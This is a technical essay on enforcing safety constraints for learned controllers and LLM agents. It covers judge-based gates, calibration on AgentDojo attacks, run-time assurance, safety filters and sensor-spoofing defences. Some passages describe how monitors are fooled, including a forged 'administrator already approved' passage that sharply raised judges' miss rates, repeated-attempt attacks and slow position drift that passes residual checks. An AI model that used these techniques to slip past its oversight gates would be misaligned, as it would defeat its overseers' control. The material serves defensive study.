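A gate can use only the data that reach it. Suppose it should accept a genuine input x and reject a forged input x′. If the attacker makes x′ identical to x, then f(x) = f(x′) for every function f, whether f is a comparison between two numbers or a neural network of any size.

A dosing model cannot reject a forged glucose reading that matches a real one without also rejecting the real one, and more training will not change that. Blocking at random doesn't help either. A rule that blocks the reading with probability p will block the genuine version with probability p and miss the forged one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is. Engineers have to add something to the input that the attacker cannot copy, such as a signature or a second measurement.

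Ray demonstrated the effect with 123 tool calls, each in two versions with the same text. In one version the instruction came from the user, who is authorised to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which is not. A judge that sees only the call has to score both versions the same. Ties count as half, so it scores 50% at picking out the unauthorised version. When Ray included the source, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. The source labels in this test were always true, and an attacker who could forge them would bring every judge back to 50%.

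Pandey and colleagues use a similar argument for assistants that make random choices. One assistant picks between two free slots at random, while another's choice depends partly on the confidential reason. Either could offer slot 10, so a monitor cannot determine from a single offer which assistant made it. Many offers under varied reasons can provide statistical evidence, though never certainty. In 80 such trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they found no leak, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but only because the program counted a difference in wording when the offered slots were the same.

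### When a judge replaces the fact

For P1, the gate must rely on a judge's estimate of whether an email contains personal information. The judge scores each proposal, and the gate blocks everything at or above some threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate actions but misses more violations. A classical result in statistics is that, for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. A better threshold or a committee of judges cannot go below that rate without additional information.

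Ray chooses the threshold by conformal calibration. The engineer collects n examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from low to high. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. If the position rounds down to zero, the gate must block everything. The method guarantees an average miss rate of at most δ, provided future violations resemble the examples.

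Ray applied the method to 23 judges and 132 items from AgentDojo, a public test set for attacks on agents. Of these items, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. At a 5% miss target, all 23 judges had to block everything. This was because of the sample size, and a perfect judge would have got the same result. Each calibration used half of the violations, 17 or 18 of them, and (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. With 19 violations in each calibration, the method could have set a threshold that didn't block everything.

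At looser targets, results start to depend on the judge. With a 10% target, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. The items were instructions without the earlier steps that might show whether a request was legitimate. Error rates on one set of cases are a poor guide to error rates on another. At the same target, a different judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant actions on a smaller set of 60 hand-picked actions.

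Ray then put gates in front of a working agent and ran it 949 times under attack in each condition. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With the stricter gate, 4 did, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. With a lighter gate, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance. The agent and both judges were small open models, much weaker than today's leading systems, so the exact rates will not carry over.

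A more lasting finding is that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs in matched pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it, because a blocked agent tried something else. Scoring a judge on recorded actions cannot reveal this, because two agents may behave identically until the first block, after which one gives up and the other tries again.

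Repeated attempts can greatly weaken a measured constraint. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. For a 1% miss rate and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. To keep that chance to 1% over 50 attempts, the judge could miss no more than about 0.02% of violations. By the calibration rule above, setting a threshold for that rate would take at least 4,999 examples of violations.

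Real attempts are not independent. If the attacker sends the same message 50 times and the judge scores it the same each time, the later attempts don't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who varies the message and learns from each block may succeed more often than the formula predicts. It therefore makes sense to limit attempts as well as improve the judge. A gate can count its own blocks exactly, and if it suspends the agent after three of them, an attacker with independent attempts succeeds about 3% of the time. But anyone who can trigger three blocks can then suspend the agent.

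Calibration also loses its guarantee once the attacker writes text for the judge. Ray added a misleading passage of 16 tokens (word fragments), which stated that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%. The other three results were inconclusive, and the miss rate fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the added passage looked suspicious. Ray used one fixed passage, and an attacker who searched for a better one could do more damage.

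Engineers could allow for this by calibrating to a stricter target, but they would need a proven upper limit on how much any permitted manipulation can raise the miss rate. Ray's bound on the chance of an unsafe run is δ + Hη, where δ is now the target for the whole run and η is that limit for each step. With H = 50 steps and η = 0.02 (two percentage points), Hη is already 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The misleading passage does not affect P2 and P3 because their checks never read the text.

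### Keeping every command inside the gate

The classic requirements for an enforcement point come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The report describes a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program. It must be tamper-proof, programs must never be able to bypass it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. If it is too large to analyse, nobody can establish that it works in every case. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.

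Anderson applies this to a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but much of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the operating system had to do the checking itself. Together with its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was too many to analyse. Testers had repeatedly broken into it, which proved that it was insecure. Anderson points out that failed attempts would not have shown that it was secure.

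NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, widens the idea to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". It cites both Anderson's report and Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which links it directly to the method behind STPA. The original three requirements are also in NIST's catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of that catalogue entry, shows that the control is not in any of the standard baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation can meet a baseline without having a reference monitor.

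A judge meets these requirements poorly. Even a small one can have half a billion weights, which nobody can analyse like a page of code. It also has to read text that the attacker may have written, so an attacker can influence its verdict without touching its files. The payment gate, by contrast, reads only a recipient, an amount and a date. It could be a few dozen lines long, and engineers could test it at and around every limit.

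A small gate does not help if commands can bypass it. Schneider notes that "no message after reading a file" holds only if the definition of sending covers every way of sending, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. For an office agent, these may include a web request, a calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document. Permission systems for agents can remove many of these routes, but the analyst still has to list them. The STPA control structure helps because it should have an arrow for every command channel, but it will omit any channel the team did not know about.

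### Acting before the effect

A gate that can only allow or block must decide as soon as the agent proposes an action. In Ray's payment example, a run in which the agent pays and then confirms is compliant, so the gate must allow the payment. But the agent may then never confirm it, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress an action or insert one the program didn't request. By combining these abilities, it can hold an action in a queue while the program continues as if the action had gone through, then release it when the whole sequence complies. Databases handle transactions similarly. With a queue, the monitor can enforce the constraint on payments by releasing each payment only after someone confirms it.

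Whether this works in practice depends on what counts as confirmation. If the user confirms by pressing a button, the payment can wait. If the confirmation is a receipt from the recipient, it will never arrive, because the payment is still in the queue. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example with email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to undo the sending. An action has to take effect before anything outside the system can respond to it.

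The engineers might instead require a confirmation within 24 hours of every payment. Each violation would then be visible in a finite record, but the gate still could not enforce the rule. Schneider makes this point about a policy that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop a program, but time keeps passing and the limit can still be exceeded. A policy can therefore be a safety property and still be impossible to enforce.

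Engineers can instead forbid any new payment while an earlier one remains unconfirmed. The gate can check its own records and block the new payment before it is sent. At most one payment is then outstanding, and a cap on its size limits the loss. This substitute does not guarantee that every payment will be confirmed, and it prevents the controller from making several payments at once.

The problem is common in STPA, because unsafe control actions include commands that the controller withholds or gives too late. Blocking cannot supply a missing command, so another component must be able to issue it before the deadline. Ligatti and colleagues mention monitors that cannot insert an action because they lack a secret key the action requires. Similarly, a backup controller without authority over the brakes could not supply a missing brake command.

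### A safe action to fall back on

These theories assume that doing nothing is acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues require that a run with no actions comply with the policy. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no effect outside the agent, so blocking cannot cause a violation. The assumption is usually close to true for payments and email, although a late payment can also do harm.

Physical processes continue when commands stop. A patient who needs insulin gets worse without it, and a drone whose steering commands are blocked keeps moving. When the gate blocks a command, it therefore has to send a substitute, and a suitable one has to exist in every state where the gate might intervene.

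A gate that allows or blocks a controller's commands has to act while a safe command still exists, and this can change the condition it checks. Suppose a drone must not run out of battery over water. If the gate intervenes only when the battery is low, the drone may already be too far from land to reach it, and every available command then leads to the same loss. Before allowing each command, the gate should therefore check that the drone could still reach land afterwards. It can calculate this from the drone's position, its remaining charge and an assumed worst wind, so the guarantee holds only if the position and charge are accurate and the wind is no worse than assumed.

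A common fallback for software agents is to ask a person. Ray's results cover this only when the person always returns a safe decision. If the strict gate in Ray's experiment had referred its blocked calls to a person, that person would have had to review 78 of every 100 calls, and would probably have started approving them without reading them.

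## Limiting what a learned controller can command

The simplest way for a gate to replace an unsafe command is to clip it to a fixed range. More elaborate designs hand control to a simple backup controller, or compute the safe command closest to the one the network proposed. Both are forms of *run-time assurance* (RTA), in which a separate, non-learned component monitors the system's state and overrides commands that would take the system out of the safe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Training determines how well the network can fly the aircraft, but its commands reach the aircraft only when the separate component lets them through.

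### Fixed caps

A cap can limit a command's size, its rate of change, or its total over a period, as the insulin pump's four-hour limit did. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a learned controller helps a simulated F-18 recover after it has left normal flight, and a fixed program limits how far and how fast the control surfaces may move. Fixed limits don't depend on position data, so an attacker who forges the aircraft's position cannot loosen them. A program like this can be very short, but choosing its limits is harder. The F-18 researchers set theirs empirically and tested the controller only in simulation.

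A hazard is a state of the system, so capping a controller's command may not prevent it. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) capped the commanded load factor, the g-force on the pilot, at 4 g on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test new flight-control software. When a pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more, the command never exceeded 4 g, but the measured load briefly did, by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers' model. A lower cap would have left room for the overshoot.

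Caps also don't depend on where the machine is. A drone limited to turning 3 degrees per second can still reverse course in a minute and fly into forbidden airspace without any command exceeding its limit.

### Switching to a backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* pairs the learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state that the backup could not handle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a working example. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

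Deciding when to switch is the hard part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The module has to switch while the system is still in that set, with a margin for what could happen before the next check.

Suppose one aircraft is closing on another that flies steadily ahead, and the two must stay at least 100 m apart. The closing speed is 20 m/s, and the backup can brake at 4 m/s². Braking to zero closing speed takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m, so at this speed the aircraft can recover from any distance of 150 m or more. But if the module checks once a second and the network can accelerate at 4 m/s², the aircraft could close another 22 m and reach a closing speed of 24 m/s before the next check. Braking would then take 72 m, so the module has to switch to the backup at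 194 m. With ten checks a second, it can wait until about 154 m.

In the traditional design, the backup then keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to the neural network, and it retrains the network during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. They tested it on systems including an artificial pancreas. An attacker who can provoke a switch with false readings also influences what the network learns, so the retraining would need care.

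Engineers may also be unable to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In outline, the software calculates where the backup would take the system after a new command, before that command goes through. If that path is safe, the software stores it and allows the command. Otherwise it rejects the command and follows the last safe path it stored. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands. This approach still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

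### Altering a command as little as possible

Switching discards the network's command, even when a small correction would be enough. A *safety filter* instead sends the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, often use *shield* for a filter that removes unsafe actions from the network's options.

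Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, give the usual form of the calculation. At every step, the filter solves this problem:

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M

"Argmin" means the value of u that makes the expression smallest, which here is the squared difference between the proposed command and the one the filter sends. Each BC_i is a *barrier constraint*:

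BC_i(x, u) = L_f h_i(x) + L_g h_i(x) u + α(h_i(x))

The formula assumes that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the system does without a command and g describes the effect of the command u. The table applies these symbols to the two aircraft, where d is the distance between them and v is their closing speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Two-aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
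| x | State of the system | d and v |
| u_des | Command the network proposes | Proposed acceleration towards the aircraft ahead |
| u | Any command the filter could send | Acceleration from −4 to 4 m/s² |
| u_act | Command the filter sends | The permitted u closest to u_des |
| M | Number of safety constraints | 1 |
| h_i(x) | Remaining room under constraint i; zero at the edge of the safe region | d − 100 − v²/8 |
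| L_f h_i(x) | Rate at which h_i changes if u is zero | −v |
| L_g h_i(x) | How much each unit of u adds to that rate | −v/4 |
| α | A strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0 | 0.5 × h, per second |

Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft can be at the minimum distance and closing too fast to avoid a collision, so the simpler choice of d − 100 for h is not enough. The term v²/8 is the distance needed for the hardest possible stop, and h is the room left over after that stop. The barrier constraint lets h shrink no faster than α(h), so the permitted rate falls to zero as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region.

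At 200 m and 20 m/s, h is 50 and the constraint becomes −20 − 5u + 25 ≥ 0, so u can be at most 1 m/s². If the network's command is to hold speed, the filter passes it unchanged. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the filter sends 1 m/s² instead. At the same speed, the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s² at 160 m and the full 4 m/s² at 150 m.

### An STPA of a filtered neural controller

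Hobbs and colleagues carried out the first STPA of a neural flight controller bounded by run-time assurance. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a network trained by reinforcement learning steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A separate envelope monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and hands control to a safety pilot on board if any crosses its limit. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

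The analysis lists six hazards. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its airspace, or manoeuvre so hard that it harms the pilot or itself. It could also lose the test data or fail to carry out the planned test. The researchers treat the last two as hazards because they count a failed mission as a loss.

Their requirements on the filter's output fall into four groups:

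- **Correction:** The filter must correct any command that would break the minimum separation or take the aircraft out of its airspace.
- **Safe manoeuvres:** The filter's own commands must respect the limits of the aircraft's structure, its flight envelope and the pilot's body.
- **Restraint:** The filter must act only when necessary.
- **Failure:** If the filter fails or cannot find a safe command, it must alert the pilot and signal the control selector, the switch that then gives the pilot control.

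The requirement for safe manoeuvres exists because the filter is also a controller, and it could avoid a collision by turning so sharply that the pilot loses consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues leave the numerical values for later, so designers still have to set acceptable rates for missed and needless corrections and decide how much noise and delay the filter must tolerate.

### Constraints that are trained for but not enforced

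The researchers also wrote four *soft safety constraints*, which they want the network to follow but do not strictly enforce. Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see the lead, and keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should stay 50 feet away from the path the lead flew during the past minute, where the jet wash is.

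Penalties during training discourage the network from breaking these constraints. The researchers chose this softer treatment because the risk often grows with time. Flying quickly through jet wash may do no harm, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or send it out of control.

Nobody knows how reliably the trained network obeys a soft constraint until someone counts its violations in simulations or test flights. The jet-wash constraint is called soft because the design enforces it weakly, but violating it could still lead to loss of control, which is on the hazard list. The filter could even steer the wingman into the jet wash while avoiding something else. Hobbs and colleagues assign that risk to the safety pilot, who must know that the filter does not protect against it.

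A drone without a pilot on board would need another solution. The four soft constraints use only positions and speeds, so a program could check them exactly if the data were reliable. A timer could permit short crossings of the jet wash. The researchers ask how hard it would be to add soft constraints to the filter.

### False position reports

Hobbs and colleagues assumed an uncontested test environment, with no adversary. Their scenarios include a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft, but an STPA-Sec analysis would have to drop the no-adversary assumption and trace how such an attack could work.

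The airframe sends the same position reports to the network, the filter and the envelope monitor, so a forged report gives the filter the same false position as the network, even though the two run separate code. Suppose the reported distance to the lead is 200 m when the true distance is 140 m, with the closing speed, braking and minimum separation from the earlier example. The filter calculates that braking would end at a separation of 150 m, so it allows the approach to continue. Even if the wingman began braking at full strength at that moment, the true separation would fall to 140 − 50 = 90 m.

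That is the best case. If the reports stay 60 m too high, the filter lets the wingman approach until the reported distance is 100 m and the true distance is 40 m. This can happen even when the network flies exactly as its developers intended, because the data it receives is false.

The analysis requires the filter to check its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits. This would catch a sudden jump of 60 m, but not a slow drift like the one in the insulin example. Adding 1 m every second produces the same error in a minute and changes the apparent closing speed by only 1 m/s. A safety pilot might notice the error by looking out of the window, but an aircraft flying without a crew doesn't have that protection.

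The designers can restore the guarantee by increasing the margin by the largest sensor error that could go undetected. If that error is 60 m, the filter keeps the reported distance at 160 m or more, plus the room needed for braking. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it applies full braking by the time the reported distance reaches 210 m, when the true distance is at least 150 m. A forged report within the 60 m bound can then make the wingman brake too early, but not too late. The other inputs need margins too. If the reported closing speed is 20 m/s but the true speed is 25 m/s, braking takes 78 m instead of 50 m.

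The separation constraint is therefore enforceable only if the wingman starts inside the safe region, its brakes deliver 4 m/s², the lead flies predictably, and the sensor errors stay within their bounds. The assumption about sensor errors needs its own security constraint, usually one that requires independent sensors.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem in flights of a small quadrotor that had to stay inside a square six metres wide. An ordinary safety filter kept it there when its position readings were unaltered. The drone left the square when the researchers froze one of the readings, scaled it to a quarter of its value or shifted it by 1.5 m. Random noise did not make it leave.

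Their improved filter assumes that at most one of eight measurements is false, without knowing which. It leaves out each measurement in turn, works out which positions and speeds fit the remaining data, and adds a margin for noise. It then sends only a command that is safe in all of those cases. With this filter, the drone stayed safe under all four attacks. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) had already developed the theory for attacks that leave several possible states, but only for measurements without noise.

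In the hardware test, the researchers copied one set of position and speed estimates and falsified the copy. The genuine readings therefore agreed perfectly, which made the test easier than a real attack, where two independent sets of sensors would differ somewhat. The proof assumes that a command exists that is safe in every plausible case. When the filter found no such command, it commanded zero velocity, which works for a drone that can hover.

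### Changed settings

An attacker could also target the filter's settings. In the Have Leash design, the crew can switch the filter off in flight and adjust its parameters, including the boundary of the permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues decided that the crew's interface should check new values before sending them to the filter. An attacker who inserts a message on the link between the interface and the filter would bypass that check.

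Three constraints would close most of this gap:

- The control selector shall pass on the network's commands only while the filter is active, and otherwise give the pilot control.
- The filter shall reject new settings while the network is flying the aircraft.
- The filter shall reject any separation distance below a minimum that the crew interface cannot change.

The researchers already assume that the crew will change the airspace boundary only while the safety pilot is flying, so the ban on changes during network control would enforce that assumption. The crew could still switch off a faulty filter, but a person would then have to fly the aircraft. All three conditions can be checked, provided that the attacker cannot forge the signals that show whether the filter is active and who has control.

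### The X-62 flight tests

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a related system on the X-62, one of the two aircraft types proposed for Have Leash, and completed all 14 planned test points in five flights. A human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break through altitude limits and the edge of the permitted airspace. The system kept the aircraft within those limits every time, and the only violations were small overshoots in g-force.

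Their software mixes two commands instead of solving the optimisation problem above. It sends (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × a backup command. For limits on position and altitude, the backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software keeps predicting where that turn would take the aircraft and how much room would remain. The weight λ is close to 0 when there is plenty of room and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control.

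A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a fair substitute for a network that issues the worst possible commands. But the tests do not cover false position data, because the pilot attacked only through the controls. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass flying without wind.

Engineers still disagree about the best method. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for small onboard computers. It describes blended commands as difficult to certify formally and notes that safety filters can *chatter*, or intervene in rapid on-off bursts. Predicting every state the system could reach avoids some of these problems but takes more computing power.

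### What the limits cost

The X-62 tests also showed some of the drawbacks. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A steeper increase in λ would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. Near the altitude floor, the system intervened earlier than the researchers wanted. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the researchers suggest further limits to prevent this. An analyst would record this loss of speed as a new scenario, since a system that protects altitude and position may still let the aircraft get dangerously slow.

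Security margins further restrict what the controller can do. With a 60 m allowance for sensor error, the wingman stays at least 160 m behind the lead even when its sensors are perfectly accurate. If the mission requires a 120 m formation, the network cannot complete the mission, and the designers have to find better sensors, accept a weaker guarantee or change the mission.

Needless interventions are also a security problem. An attacker who makes the reported distance too short can force the wingman to brake or turn away without access to the network. This may be acceptable for a test flight, but not for an aircraft that has to reach an accident site. Operators who see many false interventions may also switch the filter off.

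Some designers reduce unnecessary fallbacks by letting the learned and verified components exchange information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this exchange to perception, the part of the system that detects objects. Each new connection belongs in the control structure, because an attacker could use information from the learned component to influence the verified component that is supposed to limit it.

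### Systems without a safe fallback

All these methods except fixed caps need a safe substitute command, and not every machine has an easy one. A quadrotor can hover while its battery lasts, but a conventional aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air.

One option is to restrict operation to conditions in which a fallback exists. In Have Leash, for example, the network can take control only after a check confirms that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the airspace boundary to give the filter room to act. Another is to give control to a person, as long as that person has enough time to understand the situation. If neither is possible, the designers may have to reduce the harm with a cap, accept a measured error rate for the rest, or not use a learned controller for that task.

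Barrier filters also need an equation that predicts the effect of each command. Engineers have such equations for flying an aircraft but not for sending an email, so language-model agents need other limits, mainly on the software tools they can use.

### What the standards require

The main published standard for these designs is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft with components that have not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, including machine-learning software. The design must include an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch. Engineers must develop each of these as rigorously as the safety assessment requires, but the learned component can remain unassured.

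ASTM also requires designers to calculate the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Operators may use the system only in those conditions. If a recovery function cannot keep the aircraft within its bounds, the whole run-time assurance system has failed.

Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. In the two-aircraft example, a half-second delay at a steady 20 m/s uses up another 10 m. The standard recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against frequent switching, but it leaves the numbers to the designer. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed learned component.

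SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a separate standard meant to cover the development and assurance of aviation equipment that uses machine learning. It was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026.

The input manager is the most important part of the ASTM standard for security. The safety monitor and recovery function may use only data that have passed its checks. Many of the examples concern faults, such as out-of-range numbers, damaged messages and late updates. A forged distance that drifts by 1 m every second could pass the checks for all of these. The standard also calls for consistency checks between independently measured variables, which could expose the forgery if the attacker has not corrupted the other measurement in the same way.

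## Redundant sensing that does not use machine learning

A safety filter can allow for sensor error only if something limits that error. Engineers can get such a limit by measuring the same quantity twice, along routes that an attacker would have to corrupt separately. As a constraint, this might read:

> The planner shall act on a distance only if a second measurement agrees with it to within 5 m. The two measurements shall share no sensor, network link, power supply, software or trained model.

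A short conventional program can enforce the first sentence, because it only has to subtract one number from another, but the second sentence describes how engineers have to build the vehicle, which no program can enforce. Keeping machine learning out of the second route is also safer, because two networks trained on similar data often fail on the same manipulated image, and nobody can list the inputs on which either will fail.

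### Tracing both routes to their sources

In the control structure, the two measurements are feedback arrows into the comparison. The analyst traces each arrow back through the software, computer, network link, sensor and power supply to the light, radio wave or movement being measured, and lists everything along the way. An attacker could corrupt both readings through anything that appears on both lists. The analyst needs a diagram of the physical devices as well as the functional diagram, because two boxes in the functional diagram may run on the same computer.

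Tan and colleagues tested their secure safety filter on a quadrotor with two flight controllers. Each controller has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensor, magnetometer and barometer, so the quadrotor appears to have two separate sources of position.

| Step on the route | Shared? | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signals | Yes | Transmit false signals to both receivers |
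| Receivers and inertial sensors | No | Has to tamper with each set separately |
| Flight-controller firmware | Yes, the same release of the PX4 autopilot | Exploit one flaw in both controllers |
| Computer that compares the readings | Yes | Alter both readings, or the result |

A spoofed satellite signal could therefore corrupt the position readings from both sets at once, but the filter is built to tolerate only one false measurement.

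Definitions of independence written for accidental faults can be too weak for security analysis. *Synergistic Simplex* represents a vehicle's software as a directed graph and treats two functions as independent if there is no path from either one to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this definition even though they use the same sensor data. The paper assumes that no sensor fails, so the definition is reasonable there, but an attacker who injects false data at the sensor affects both functions. A security analyst should require that the two functions have no common ancestor in the graph.

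The same distinction applies to the non-learned obstacle detector in that design, which comes from *Perception Simplex* (2022). It groups the points from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, by fixed geometric rules. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, it would find anything at least 0.7 m tall at 50 m. It detects obstacles that the neural network misses. But the network in the experiments used the same LiDAR, so the detector adds a second way of interpreting the data, not a second source of data.

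### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

Suppose each of two range sensors gives a badly wrong reading once in 10,000 uses. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million uses. The general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that the second sensor fails when the first has failed. It equals 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. Heavy rain can already make both more likely to fail together, and an attacker who reaches both can raise P(B | A) to almost 1. If such an attack affected one use in a million, joint failures would be about 100 times as common as the multiplication predicts. Even that estimate flatters the design, because nobody knows the rate of attacks in advance and an attacker can wait for the moment when a false reading does the most harm.

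When assessing redundant sensing, it is useful to count what an attacker has to corrupt. Trentinaglia, Koch and Bodden do this in *Using Attack and Failure Propagation Analysis for Context-Aware Security Control Suggestions* with *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of attacks and failures that cause a hazard. In their example, a car brakes for a phantom obstacle only if somebody spoofs the camera and the radar value is also wrong, because the cruise control compares the two. The headlights have no such comparison, so spoofing the camera alone can turn them off. If the analyst finds that one network switch carries both camera and radar data, they have to add a cut set containing only that switch.

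### Comparing two sensors and voting among three

Let d be the true distance, and let d₁ and d₂ be the two readings. The comparison accepts them if |d₁ − d₂| ≤ 5 m. If the second sensor is uncompromised and exact, then d₂ = d, and any error above 5 m in the first reading causes an alarm. At a true distance of 150 m, a forged reading of 155 m passes and one of 156 m does not. If the attacker changes both readings to 210 m, their difference is zero and the 60 m error passes. An attacker who controls both readings can introduce an error of any size this way, so the comparison no longer bounds the error.

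Real sensors have some error, so the bound becomes 5 m + ε, where ε is the uncompromised sensor's maximum error. The readings must also refer to the same moment, because a 0.1 s delay at a closing speed of 20 m/s adds 2 m to the difference between them.

A smaller threshold reduces the error an attacker can introduce undetected but causes more false alarms. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 m. If the errors are normally distributed, that difference would exceed a 5 m threshold in about 0.04% of comparisons, or once every four minutes at ten comparisons a second. Engineers could wait for three disagreements in a row before raising an alarm, but the program would need a safe rule for the first two readings, when the error could be of any size.

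One such rule is to use the shorter of the two distances. As long as one sensor is uncompromised, the distance used is never longer than that sensor's reading. An attacker can make the vehicle brake too early but cannot bring it closer than it would come using the uncompromised sensor alone. In the wingman example, where the danger was a reading that was too long, this rule would leave only the uncompromised sensor's error to cover.

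With three sensors, the program can take the middle reading. If only one sensor is corrupt, the middle reading lies between the two correct readings or equals one of them, however large the forgery. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) extends this to N sensors of which an attacker controls at most q. The program averages the readings in every group of N − q sensors and uses the group whose readings lie closest to their average. The guarantee requires N − 2q ≥ 1, so the program needs at least three sensors to tolerate one corrupt sensor and five to tolerate two.

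Sensors exposed to the same attack don't add useful votes. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates false satellite signals that shift a whole group of drones. At a drift of 1 cm per second for 400 seconds, the position error reached 3.6 m. Trusted reference points, or anchors, kept the error to about 0.5 m. But when all the anchors drifted in line with the attack, a check based on the median detected the attack only 12% of the time. Adding a correction step raised detection to 97%.

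### Physical laws and slow drift

A program can also compare a reading with what physics predicts. If an aircraft is 200 m away and closing at 20 m/s, the distance a second later should be about 180 m. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the *residual*, r. The common *chi-squared test* raises an alarm if

r²/S > threshold

where S is the variance of normal residuals. With several measurements, the left side becomes rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is a list of residuals and S is their covariance matrix. A usual threshold for one measurement is 3.841, which about 5% of normal readings exceed.

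If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1 m, a reading of 187 m gives 7² = 49 and sets off the alarm. A reading of 181.9 m gives 3.61 and passes. If the program then starts its next prediction from that reading, the attacker can add another 1.9 m each second and build up an error of 57 m in half a minute. Most systems move their estimate only part of the way towards each new reading, which slows the attack.

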